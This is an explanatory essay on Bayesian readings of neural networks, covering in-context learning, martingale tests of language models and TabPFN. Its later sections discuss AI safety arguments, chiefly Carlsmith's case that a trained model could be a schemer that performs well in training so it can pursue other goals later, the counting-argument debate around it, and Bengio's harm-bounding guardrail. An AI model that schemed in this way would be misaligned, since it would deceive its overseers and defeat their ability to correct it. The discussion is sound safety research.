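Researchers can estimate the learning coefficient near a trained network by running a noisy version of SGD around it and recording how much the loss rises. Levine reports that in some small networks the estimate jumps at particular moments in training. These jumps resemble the posterior's switch from a simpler region to a more complex one at 9,100 records. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that experiments have confirmed such switches for Bayesian learning in small models, but calls the link to the stages of SGD training conjectural. Levine suggests first trying to prove the link in networks without nonlinear units. These networks also learn in stages, and their training equations can be solved exactly from suitable starting weights.

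## Models that learn from their prompt

A network can also be Bayesian in what it does after training, when its weights no longer change. Language models given a few worked examples in the prompt can often handle the next case correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning, and many explain it as Bayesian inference about which task the examples come from.

The predictor with the lowest risk is provably Bayesian when every training sequence comes from a randomly drawn task. Experiments show that trained networks often come close to this predictor on tasks like those in training. It is much less clear that the language models people use update coherently on whatever is in their prompt.

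### Training on many coins

The machine described earlier makes coins with heads probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. For each training sequence, a programmer takes a new coin and tosses it 100 times. The programmer then trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each toss from the earlier ones. The training uses log loss and includes no explicit prior.

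Among the sequences that begin with three heads, the fourth toss is heads 80% of the time. The network's average loss at that point is therefore lowest if it forecasts 80%, as the Bayesian learner with a uniform prior does.

The general argument takes only a few lines. Let q(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) be the probability that the network gives to token i after reading the earlier tokens. Its expected loss on a sequence is

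Σᵢ E[−ln q(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)].

Training sequences with the same beginning come from different tasks θ, in proportions given by the posterior. Across those sequences, the next token therefore has the distribution

p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) = ∫ p(yᵢ | θ, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) × posterior(θ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) dθ,

which is the posterior predictive. As with any log-loss forecast, the expected loss at each position is lowest when q equals p.

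Both framings can therefore be true of the same network. Training by empirical risk minimisation produced one setting of the weights, which is a point estimate. With those weights, the network takes a prompt and returns a Bayesian forecast based on a posterior over coins rather than weights. Even a strict frequentist can accept the prior, because it describes how often each kind of coin occurs in training.

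The theorem is about an ideal network with enough capacity, unlimited training sequences and perfect optimisation. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, analyse how far a trained network falls short. With squared loss, its expected error in estimating the task splits into two parts:

error = gap to the Bayesian prediction + posterior variance.

After three heads, the posterior variance of θ is 0.027. A network that forecasts 75% instead of 80% adds a gap of 0.05², or 0.0025. More training can close the gap but can't reduce the posterior variance, which falls only when the prompt contains more tosses. Wakayama and Suzuki prove that the gap shrinks as the number and length of the training prompts grow, provided the network has enough learned features. Their proof covers a simplified transformer that averages over the examples in its prompt and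 so ignores their order.

### How close trained transformers come

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured the gap in several experiments by comparing transformers with a Bayesian predictor that is given the process generating the training sequences, but not the parameters of the sequence it is predicting. They report losses in bits (base-2 logarithms), so one bit is 0.69 in the units used so far.

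Researchers trained one small transformer on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with every possible bias. They then tested both on coins of the first kind. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two corresponding Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits, so the narrower training helped the transformer almost exactly as much as the better prior helped the Bayesian predictor.

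A harder task used 16 symbols, each standing for a pair of hidden values. The two values evolved independently, and the code that linked pairs to symbols changed with every sequence. A predictor that infers the code needs to learn two small tables of probabilities instead of one large one. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian predictor's loss was 0.038 bits per prediction higher than that of a predictor given a full description of the source. For transformers with eight layers and extra training, the excess was 0.040 bits. For those with two layers, it was 0.13 to 0.14 bits, slightly worse than the 0.124 of a Bayesian predictor that does not model the pairs. The theorem would describe the ideal network equally well in both cases, but only the larger transformers came close to it.

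Feder and Urbanke also tested whether the Bayesian predictor could forecast a transformer's mistakes. They trained transformers on pairs with a fixed code, then scrambled the code without retraining. In one setting, they calculated that the Bayesian predictor's excess loss would settle at 2.237 bits. After 1,024 symbols, the excess loss was 2.299 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 2.309 for the transformer. This close match is stronger evidence than agreement on the training tasks, where any good predictor would do well.

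### Recovering a posterior from generated tosses

A forecast for the next toss gives only the average of the posterior. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) recover the rest of the posterior by letting the transformer continue its own output, a method called predictive Monte Carlo.

In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer on sequences of coin tosses, with a uniform prior on the coin's bias, and gave it a prompt of 32 tosses, 5 of them ones. The transformer repeatedly sampled the next toss from its own forecast and added it to the prompt. After many tosses, the researchers recorded the share of ones in the whole sequence. Over many runs from the same prompt, the shares closely followed the Beta(6,28) distribution, which is the exact Bayesian posterior and has a mean of 17.6% and a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. When the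 prompt was empty, the shares followed the uniform prior.

The method works because a Bayesian's forecasts change with each new toss. If the first few generated tosses are ones, the forecast for later ones rises and the sequence settles at a higher share of ones, while another run settles lower. By de Finetti's theorem, the distribution of these long-run shares is the posterior. A model that forecast 17.6% at every step would make the same first prediction, but all its long continuations would contain about 17.6% ones.

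Different posteriors can give the same average prediction. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two unknown weights, where the prediction is the sum of each weight times its input. The only observation is an output of 1 when both inputs are 1, so the weights probably add up to about 1. Under a bell-shaped prior, the posterior is a single cloud centred on (0.5, 0.5). Under a prior that makes weights of zero likely, much of the posterior lies near (1, 0) and (0, 1), but its mean is still (0.5, 0.5). For inputs of 1 and −1, both posteriors give an average prediction of 0, although the likely outputs are near 0 under the first and near 1 or −1 under the second. A researcher who compares only average predictions can't tell which posterior a transformer's behaviour matches.

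Predictive Monte Carlo requires the sequences that the trained transformer generates to be exchangeable, at least in the long run, and Aswadi and colleagues say this is hard to check. In one experiment, they used prompts from outside the training tasks and got a distribution that matched neither of the posteriors they had calculated. They could not tell whether the transformer had departed from both posteriors or predictive Monte Carlo had failed.

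### Remembering tasks and generalising beyond them

In the coin example, every training sequence used a new coin. Suppose the programmer instead makes many sequences with just two coins, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time. The ideal predictor then has a prior over only those two coins. If someone gives it 60 heads in 100 tosses of a new coin, the odds in favour of the 80% coin are 4²⁰, or about a trillion to one, and it forecasts heads at 80%. A predictor with a uniform prior over all coins forecasts about 60%.

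Researchers call the first predictor memorising and the second generalising. Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on different numbers of tasks, all drawn from one broad distribution. Those trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, while those trained on many behaved like the generalising one, even though the memorising predictor still had the lower expected loss on the training distribution. Carroll and colleagues found that, with an intermediate number of tasks, a transformer can generalise at first and move towards memorising later in training.

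Aswadi and colleagues reproduced both effects in the posteriors they recovered for coloured balls drawn from urns, linear regression, and sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. For the urns, the switch appeared in the posteriors but not in the predictions they compared.

The switch limits what we can conclude from the theorem. With a finite set of training tasks, the Bayesian predictor that minimises the expected loss is the memorising one, but users usually want the generalising one. When training produces the generalising predictor, this must be due to the network and the training method, as is ordinary networks' tendency to learn simple functions.

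Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, used an approximate posterior over the weights to study a similar switch. They gave a transformer examples of a rule, such as "the remainder of 2x + 3y after division by a fixed number", and tested whether it could apply the rule to new values of x and y. When they trained it on 256 or 512 rules instead of 32, it began to handle rules that were not in its training data, and its estimated epistemic uncertainty dropped sharply. They suggest using this drop to detect generalisation without labelled test data.

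Their experiment has a posterior over weights and, implicitly, another over rules. When they put more examples in the prompt, the aleatoric uncertainty fell, although more information isn't supposed to reduce it. This is probably because each sampled setting of the weights already averages over the rules that fit the prompt, so applying the entropy formula to the weights counts ignorance about the rule as noise.

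### Prior-data fitted networks

Some researchers train transformers this way on purpose. To build a prior-data fitted network, they express the prior as a program that generates artificial datasets, then train a transformer to predict the held-out outputs in each one. Given a whole real dataset and a new input in its prompt, the network returns an approximate posterior predictive distribution without further training.

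The best-known example is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), TabPFN was trained on about 130 million synthetic datasets. A program generated them using structural causal models, in which each column depends on some of the others plus noise. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that this kind of training requires no real tables. The original TabPFN took at most 1,000 rows and 100 numerical columns, enough for the hospital's 1,000 discharge records. The newest version takes up to a million rows.

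This avoids the integral over a network's weights that makes ordinary Bayesian neural networks so difficult. It also makes the prior a program that other people can read and run. The forecasts still depend on that prior, and *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes TabPFN's uncertainty as tightly linked to it. If readmissions arise in a way the program rarely simulates, the network's error bars may therefore be unreliable. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026) proposes diagnosing the prior by checking whether each real task has a synthetic one close to it.

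TabPFN returns a forecast for the next record, not a posterior over the process behind the table. *TabMGP* (2025) recovers a posterior by having TabPFN generate further records, much as Aswadi and colleagues did for coins. If the forecasts were exactly the posterior predictive of some Bayesian model, this would give that model's ordinary posterior, as *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) notes. The usual condition for the method is that forecasts don't drift on average as the network extends its own output. *PFN-TS* (2026) reports that TabPFN doesn't meet this condition exactly, though there is some evidence that it meets weaker ones.

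### The martingale test

The same condition has become the main test of whether language models are Bayesian. Their training text doesn't come from a program that draws tasks from a known prior, so there is usually no exact posterior to compare them with. Xie and colleagues showed in 2022 that an ideal predictor trained on text from a mixture of simple sources would learn in context by Bayesian inference. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that this result depends on assumptions about those sources and does not extend to arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

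Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, proposed testing whether a model's forecasts form a martingale, meaning that the expected next forecast equals the current one. For example, a Bayesian with a uniform prior who has seen three heads in three tosses forecasts heads at 80%. Suppose this learner generates the next toss from that forecast. There is an 80% chance of heads, which raises the forecast to 5/6, and a 20% chance of tails, which lowers it to 4/6. The average new forecast is 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 4/6, which is still 80%, because a toss the learner generated itself carries no information about the coin.

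Falck and colleagues imagine a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to predict the rest. If the model's forecasts drift as it adds invented patients, the company may stop the trial early because of evidence that doesn't exist.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4, all now several generations old. Most models passed when they were given 50 coin tosses and generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent when they generated 100. In one experiment with numbers from a bell curve, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts about symptoms and diseases. In a separate test, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 fell more slowly with more data than a Bayesian's would. The researchers concluded that in-context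 learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

They acknowledge that long continuations are a harsh test. If a model has a 1% chance of going astray at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. They therefore relied mostly on short continuations.

The test also assumes that the order of the data carries no information. The forecaster who always gives a 60% chance to a repeat of the last toss fails it, because after a head the forecast is 60% heads for the next toss but 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, for the toss after that. Yet this forecaster would be coherent if tosses really did tend to repeat. Order usually matters in text, so a model might treat a list of digits as a pattern to continue. The failures therefore rule out a Bayesian who regards the data as exchangeable, but not every kind of Bayesian. The drug company still has a problem, because it knows that the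 order of its patients is irrelevant and needs forecasts that reflect this.

### What order sensitivity costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exact Bayesian predictors for exchangeable data. They ask instead how much log loss the deviations cost. For any set of examples, they show that

average excess loss over orderings = excess loss of the averaged forecast + cost of using a single ordering.

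Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 80%, and a model forecasts 70% when it is given the examples in one order and 90% in the other. The excess losses are 0.026 and 0.044, an average of 0.035. The average of the two forecasts is 80%, which has no excess loss, so the entire 0.035 comes from using a single ordering.

Two Qwen2.5 models were tested on predicting coin tosses, with 1% of a uniform forecast mixed into each model's own. With 256 tosses in the prompt, the excess loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. That alone doesn't favour a Bayesian reading, because after 256 tosses the Bayesian forecast and the observed frequency are almost the same. They differ more after only four tosses, and there the smaller model's forecasts, averaged over orderings, were 0.011 bits from the Bayesian forecast and 0.145 bits from the observed frequency.

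In small transformers that Chlon and colleagues trained themselves, the order of the tosses made a difference only when the network encoded each token's position. But language models need this information, because word order affects meaning.

Averaging over different orderings of the prompt lowers the log loss more on some tasks than on others. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, averaging over 16 orderings of the examples lowered it only from 0.7235 to 0.7212. When models answered questions using a set of passages whose order was arbitrary, averaging lowered the loss by 0.104 per token for one model and 0.010 for another.

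Chlon and colleagues make a good case for measuring the size of violations. Their phrase "Bayesian in expectation" is a stronger claim. It needs evidence that the averaged forecasts are close to the Bayesian ones, because averaging over all orderings removes order dependence from any predictor, Bayesian or not. They show this closeness mainly for simple numerical tasks. Also, a user who asks once gets the forecast for one ordering, not the average.

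### Posterior sampling in bandit problems

A transformer can fail these tests even after training designed to make it Bayesian. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (2026), Chen, Du and colleagues studied bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. A standard Bayesian strategy, Thompson sampling, draws one hypothesis about the payouts from the posterior and plays the machine that would be best if that hypothesis were true. The probability that it plays a given machine therefore equals the posterior probability that the machine is the best.

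The Decision-Pretrained Transformer is trained with log loss on many such problems to predict the best machine from a record of earlier plays. By the same argument as for the coins, the ideal network's forecast is the posterior probability that each machine is the best. Choosing each machine with its forecast probability would be Thompson sampling.

Chen and colleagues tested this transformer and two variants that also predict payouts. In one test, they changed the record without changing what it implies about the machines, for example by sorting the plays by payout. This changed the choice probabilities in every setting. The variants also failed nearly all the martingale tests, even though one of them earned about as much as Thompson sampling in some problems. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt the networks to ignore order, sorting no longer affected them, but they still failed the other tests,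 so order sensitivity is not the main cause of the failures.

These results show clearly that the violations exist, but not that they are large. Each test used 5,000 samples, enough for an average probability shift of 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to give a p-value of around 10⁻¹². Sorted records are also extremely rare in training, so errors on them barely affect the average loss that the network is trained to minimize. The martingale failures are harder to excuse, because in those tests the variants were continuing their own output.

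### Training models to update coherently

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, looked for drift in a more ordinary use of language models. They asked Llama 3.1 8B the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, keeping its earlier answers in the prompt. Its probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled.

They reduced the drift by putting a few independently generated answers in the prompt before the sequence began, and by fine-tuning the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. On CommonsenseQA questions, the two methods together gave a calibration error of 0.067, compared with 0.107 when the model answered once. Accuracy was nearly the same.

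Kim and colleagues suggest that the settled probabilities are the model's true belief. Their accuracy figures make this doubtful. Without either remedy, the answers from the long sequences were right 50% of the time on CommonsenseQA, while a single direct answer was right 78% of the time. The probabilities could also settle because the model copies its own earlier answers, whether or not those answers are good. Less drift didn't always mean better calibration. Adding five answers to the prompt, without fine-tuning, reduced the drift but raised the calibration error from 0.127 to 0.197. Kim and colleagues stress that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but doesn't guarantee calibration. For example, a forecaster who always predicts 70% has no drift but can still be poorly calibrated.

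Another approach is to train a model on the answers of a Bayesian program. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, compared versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, the model chooses among three flights and is then told which one the user preferred, so it can gradually infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. One version was trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian program, and another on the users' true choices.

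The version trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations agreed with that program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices. The original model did little better than chance. The comparison favours the first version because it had learned to imitate the program used as the test's standard. But true choices are the usual training signal, and with unlimited data and log loss, training on them would also lead to a posterior predictive. The 69% agreement shows how far ordinary fine-tuning can fall short of that limit.

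Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read estimates of the user's preferences from activity in the middle layers of both fine-tuned versions, more accurately in the one trained on the Bayesian's recommendations. They then put each version's estimates into the exact formula for choosing a flight. The Bayesian-trained version was already choosing about as well as its estimates allowed, while the other had information about the user that its recommendations didn't reflect. Transferring the better estimates into the weaker version improved its choices, but not to the level of the stronger one, so part of what it lacked was the ability to turn beliefs about the user into a choice of flight.

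## What each framing says about behaviour outside the training data

Most tests give a model inputs much like its training data, but arguments about AI safety often concern inputs that training never covered, such as a first real chance to act without supervision. The data alone don't determine what a model will do on those inputs, just as eight different rules fit the hospital's five recorded types of patient. Predicting the model's behaviour therefore requires an assumption about which of the fitting functions training tends to produce. People who think of training as curve fitting tend to assume something different from people who think of it as a search for explanations.

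### Networks as fitted curves

Davis (2024) argues for the curve-fitting picture in *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*. The title's last five words mean "deep neural networks". Davis avoids the usual vocabulary because words like "training" suggest a wild animal that might turn on its owner, while the textbooks describe a method for fitting functions to examples.

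The essay responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that training a system on a loss function doesn't make the system pursue that loss function as a goal. Davis agrees, but asks why anyone would want it to. If someone fits a straight line by minimising squared error, the line contains no representation of squared error. Likewise, the hospital's readmission formula consists of the numbers 0.8 and −1.55. The log loss determined these numbers during training, but the formula doesn't try to lower it. On this view, asking whether a network "wants" a low loss is a category error.

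Davis reads a famous 2013 result the same way. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues built a program that learned to play Atari games from the screen. An older method, Q-learning, keeps a table of how well each action is expected to turn out in each state of the game. In Pong, a state is six numbers (two paddle positions and the ball's position and velocity), and the same six almost never recur, so the table is useless. Mnih and colleagues replaced it with a network that gives similar values to similar states. Described this way, the program sounds much less alarming than it does when described as a digital brain teaching itself to play.

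Davis doesn't conclude that AI is safe. Suppose someone fits a function that predicts how much money each action will add to a bank account, then uses a search to pick the action with the highest prediction. If theft brings in money, the system will steal, even though the function generalises exactly as its designer expected. Davis thinks people are more likely to build a dangerous agent deliberately, with fitted functions as parts, than to find one hidden inside a fitted function, but he doesn't rule out a hidden one.

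One commenter on the essay replied that the word "function" leaves out how the network computes its answer. A good chess move depends on what the opponent could do next, so a network that turns positions into good moves probably looks ahead in some way. Training looks for accurate functions, and it might find one that runs a search of its own. A conventional chess program is also a function from positions to moves, so calling a network a function doesn't rule out that it searches for ways to reach a goal.

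Another commenter considered a network with the lowest possible loss. On the training distribution, it behaves exactly as if it were trying to minimise that loss, whether or not it represents the loss anywhere. We can't infer from this how it will behave on inputs outside the distribution, where we have to trust its inductive bias.

A third commenter objected that learning theory has no measure of simplicity that predicts what networks learn easily. Suppose each string is labelled by whether the number of 1s at a few secret positions is odd. A tiny circuit can compute this label, but networks can hardly learn it if some of the labels are wrong. Yet networks have learned to predict the shapes of proteins, after scientists had searched for the regularities for decades without finding them. The commenter also called all published bounds for deep networks vacuous. Wilson reports some that are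 not, but they cover only new data from the same source as the training data.

Davis seems right about the loss, and this removes one bad argument for expecting dangerous goals. It leaves open which function training finds.

### Networks as short programs

Zach Furman argued more specifically in 2026 that deep learning works because it resembles a search for short programs that explain the data. The ideal version of this search is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s.

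Solomonoff induction is a Bayesian method whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs. In one version, each program reads the data so far and outputs probabilities for the next symbol. A program of K bits gets a prior weight of 2^(−K). If programs of 100 and 110 bits fit the data equally well but disagree about the next symbol, the shorter one has 1,024 times the weight.

The method's forecast is an average that includes every program, so it gives any data at least 2^(−K) times the probability that a given K-bit program gives. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, so the method's total loss exceeds the program's by at most 0.69K. For a 1,000-bit program this is 693, however long the data are. Like the bound for the gambler with a billion tipsters, this one holds wherever the data come from.

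No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, and the weight it gives a program depends on the program's length, which varies with the programming language. Changing the language changes the guarantee only by a constant, which stops mattering as data accumulate. But if two programs agree on all the data, changing the language can reverse which one gets more weight, and more data on which they agree won't change that ranking.

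Furman distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is trivially true: programs are functions, so a search for programs is a search for functions. The second is that training a network, which looks like generic curve fitting, approximates Solomonoff induction. This would be surprising, since nobody builds in a preference for short programs or knows an efficient way to search for them. Polynomial regression also fits functions, but it searches only a narrow class that someone chose in advance.

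Furman's clearest evidence is a small transformer that learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, and the network trained on about 30% of them. It soon memorised those pairs while doing no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers who examined the weights found that the network had placed the numbers around a circle and was adding angles. For example, 100 sits at 318.6° and 50 at 159.3°. The angles add up to 477.9°, which is the same direction as 117.9°, the position of 37, and 37 is the right answer. (The real network uses several such circles at once.)

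Adding angles and memorising fit the training pairs equally well, so the difference shows only on new pairs. Furman also cites an image network in which a detector for dog heads takes its input from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network reuses its simpler detectors for many kinds of object, as a programmer reuses subroutines.

Furman admits that such clean examples are rare. They might be exceptions, or researchers might lack the tools to find more. When neuroscientists applied their methods to an old microprocessor running video games, they couldn't work out how it functioned, even though it was running programs. Furman also describes two theoretical gaps. Weights vary continuously, so on a path between two networks that implement different programs, there is no obvious point where one program becomes the other. It is also unclear how small downhill steps could find short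 programs when the known general searches take exponential time.

Another objection is that training adjusts the weights of a circuit with a fixed size and running time, while Solomonoff's prior compares programs of every length. Part of the answer may be that many weights can have no effect, so a large network can act like a smaller one. The addition example is strong evidence that training can find an algorithm where memorising would have done equally well. But the researchers had penalised large weights, and Furman accepts that this penalty caused the change, so the example doesn't establish a general preference for short programs.

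Even a general preference for short programs could be bad for safety. For addition, the shortest program that fits the training data is the one we want. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that human values may be different, because they include many exceptions and fine distinctions. A shortcut that complies with the developers' instructions on most training inputs may be simpler than a program that really follows them.

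Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make the point with singular learning theory. Until there is enough data, a simple misaligned solution can have more posterior probability than a complex aligned one with a lower loss, as the simpler region did in the earlier example. If the two solutions behave identically in training, more data of the same kind will never make the aligned one more probable. The authors acknowledge that SGD doesn't necessarily find the solutions with the highest posterior probability.

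### Counting goals

The best-known argument about which function training will find is based on counting the possible goals. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether an advanced AI might perform well in training to gain power later, and calls such an AI a schemer. Carlsmith estimates a probability of about 25% that a model trained with standard methods would be a schemer, if it is goal-directed and understands its own situation.

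Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during each episode, the period over which training scores its behaviour. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to do well. It might value gold coins in the episode, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, because each of these goals gives it a reason to collect coins now so that it can pursue the goal later. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well, so other things being equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

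Carlsmith doubts this strict version of the argument. Suppose a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we want to guess where Bob ate. If each restaurant is equally likely, the chance that he ate Chinese food is 91%. If we think Bob picks a cuisine first and don't know his taste, the chance is closer to 50%. SGD may similarly favour one type of model over another, regardless of how many models of each type exist.

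Selection during training can also overcome a very large numerical advantage. If there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each training step could halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps could cancel the advantage. Large training runs have far more steps. Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy" version of the argument, whose only claim is that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good reason to think training avoids it.

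### The same argument applied to overfitting

Belrose and Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums. A function picked at random from all those that fit the examples would get about one in 20,000 of the other problems right, but real networks do generalise on this task.

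This happens even though networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such networks by rewarding wrong answers on separate examples. The networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on test data, and their weights were often close to those of networks that generalised well.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities, as with Bob's restaurants. They also doubt that an AI has a goal stored separately from the rest of its behaviour. They think networks learn many habits that suit particular situations, and that a goal is a convenient summary of those habits. They put the probability that scheming arises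 spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

Carlsmith accepted that hazy reasoning would have led people to expect overfitting, but thought this was reasonable before anyone had trained such networks. If Bob goes golfing in a city with far more cinemas than golf courses, we learn that he likes golf, but not where he eats. Similarly, to draw a conclusion about scheming from SGD's tendency to find functions that generalise, we would need to know which property of those functions leads SGD to them, and whether schemers share it. A schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards, so it isn't obviously like a network that memorises its examples.

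Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, thought the parody should have counted programs instead of functions. Only one line passes through a set of points, but many programs draw it, because a program can contain any amount of irrelevant text. If every 1,000-bit program is equally likely and drawing the line takes 50 bits, the other 950 bits can be anything, so 2^950 programs draw the line. Memorising the points takes 200 bits, and specifying arbitrary answers everywhere else takes another 100, which leaves 700 free. There are 2^100 such memorising functions, each with 2^700 programs, for a total of 2^800. The line is therefore 2^150 times as likely as memorisation, even though there are far more memorising functions.

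The 100 arbitrary bits don't affect the result, because each one doubles the number of memorising functions but halves the number of programs that implement each function. The result depends on the line taking 50 bits and storing the points taking 200. This is why a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay called counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin.

### Goals, programs and weights

The same calculation can favour either schemers or models with the intended goal, depending on the bit counts assumed. Suppose specifying the intended goal takes 300 bits. A schemer can have any goal, so the bits that specify its goal cancel out, but it needs 200 bits of extra machinery to work out that good behaviour serves that goal for now. Schemers as a group are then 2^100 times as probable as models with the intended goal. If we swap the two numbers, they are less probable by the same factor.

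Nobody knows how many extra bits a schemer or a non-schemer would need, and both numbers may be small. Carlsmith points out that any advanced model will need detailed concepts of honesty and human values, so a non-schemer may need only a few extra bits to point to them. A capable model will also know how to plan, so it may need little extra machinery to scheme. But scheming takes extra reasoning, and Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs any advantage of a simpler goal. A prior that penalises long running times as well as long programs would therefore be less favourable to schemers.

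| What gets equal weight | Line or memorised points | Non-schemer or schemer |
|---|---|---|
| Each function or goal | Memorised points, by 2^100 | Schemer, by the number of possible goals |
| Each type of model | Even odds | Even odds |
| Each 1,000-bit program | Line, by 2^150 | Depends on the length of the intended goal and of the scheming machinery |
| Each setting of a network's weights | In small experiments, mostly functions that generalise | Unknown |

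Each row is a different prior. The last is the closest to real training, though the experiments on random networks showed that SGD departs from it. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the choice of prior to a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. How likely is a random chord of a circle to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle? The answer depends on how we draw the chord. It is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point on a random radius as its midpoint, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random from anywhere in the disc.

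One commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare in almost any space that wasn't built to favour them. The reply was that this is itself a counting argument, applied to spaces of goals instead of individual goals. Most DNA sequences that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse might produce creatures without legs, yet evolution often produces legs. A selection process can make a rare property common, and we don't know how hard it is to do this for friendliness.

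Some evidence comes from a model trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The model learned to go right instead of to the coin. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay noted that putting the coin elsewhere in a few percent of training episodes was enough to fix this. By a counting argument, many strange rules should also fit the new episodes, but the model learned the intended one. However, the model was far too simple to scheme, and a capable schemer would simply behave well in the extra episodes too.

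The parody succeeds against the strict counting argument, because weighting functions equally leads to a plainly false prediction. But it doesn't support a figure as low as 0.1%. A prior that explains why networks generalise might still favour schemers, and finding out whether it does would take evidence about the inductive biases of training.

### Acting on the most cautious plausible hypothesis

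Another response is to keep the competing hypotheses and check what each one predicts before acting. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proved bounds on the probability of harm for a Bayesian predictor that does this.

Suppose an AI agent proposes an action, and the predictor has two hypotheses. The first has 99% of the posterior probability and implies that the action is harmless. The second has 1% and implies a 90% chance of harm. The averaged forecast is a 0.9% chance of harm, so a rule that blocks anything above 1% would let the action through, even though the chance of harm is 90% if the second hypothesis is true. If the prior is right, the average is a good forecast over many such cases, but it doesn't bound the chance of harm from this particular action.

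Let wᵢ be the posterior weight of hypothesis i and hᵢ the chance of harm it predicts. For the true hypothesis, the product of the two can't exceed the largest such product for any hypothesis. The true chance of harm is therefore at most that largest product divided by the true hypothesis's weight. We don't know this weight, but it is unlikely to become very small. If the data really come from the true hypothesis, 1 divided by its weight doesn't rise on average as data arrive. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight never falls below δ times its prior value, so

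true chance of harm ≤ max(wᵢhᵢ) / (δ × prior weight of the true hypothesis).

In the example, the largest product is 0.009. If the true hypothesis had a prior weight of 10% and δ is 5%, the bound on the chance of harm is 0.009/0.005, or 180%, which is too high to show that the action is safe. To guarantee a chance of harm below 1%, every product would have to be below 0.00005. A hypothesis with 1% of the posterior could then block any action for which it predicted more than a 0.5% chance of harm.

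This bound doesn't require independent records, or new inputs that resemble old ones. It therefore holds even when more data of the same kind can't reduce the uncertainty, such as uncertainty about which of the hospital's two rules about children is right. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent records. If the hypotheses make different predictions about those records, the true one eventually has the most weight, though the theorem gives no limit on how much data this takes. From then on, the hypothesis with the largest product predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

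Both results assume that the true hypothesis is among those considered. The learner that considered only coins with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.7 became almost certain of a false hypothesis, and a harm predictor could do the same. A broader prior makes this less likely, but gives each hypothesis less weight. If the true hypothesis had a prior weight of one in a million, the limit on each product would fall to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the rule would block almost everything. Someone also has to define harm well enough for every hypothesis to predict it.

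In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed building an AI around this kind of prediction, which they call Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own, and could act as a guardrail by blocking an agent's action when the estimated chance of harm was too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June that year to develop it.

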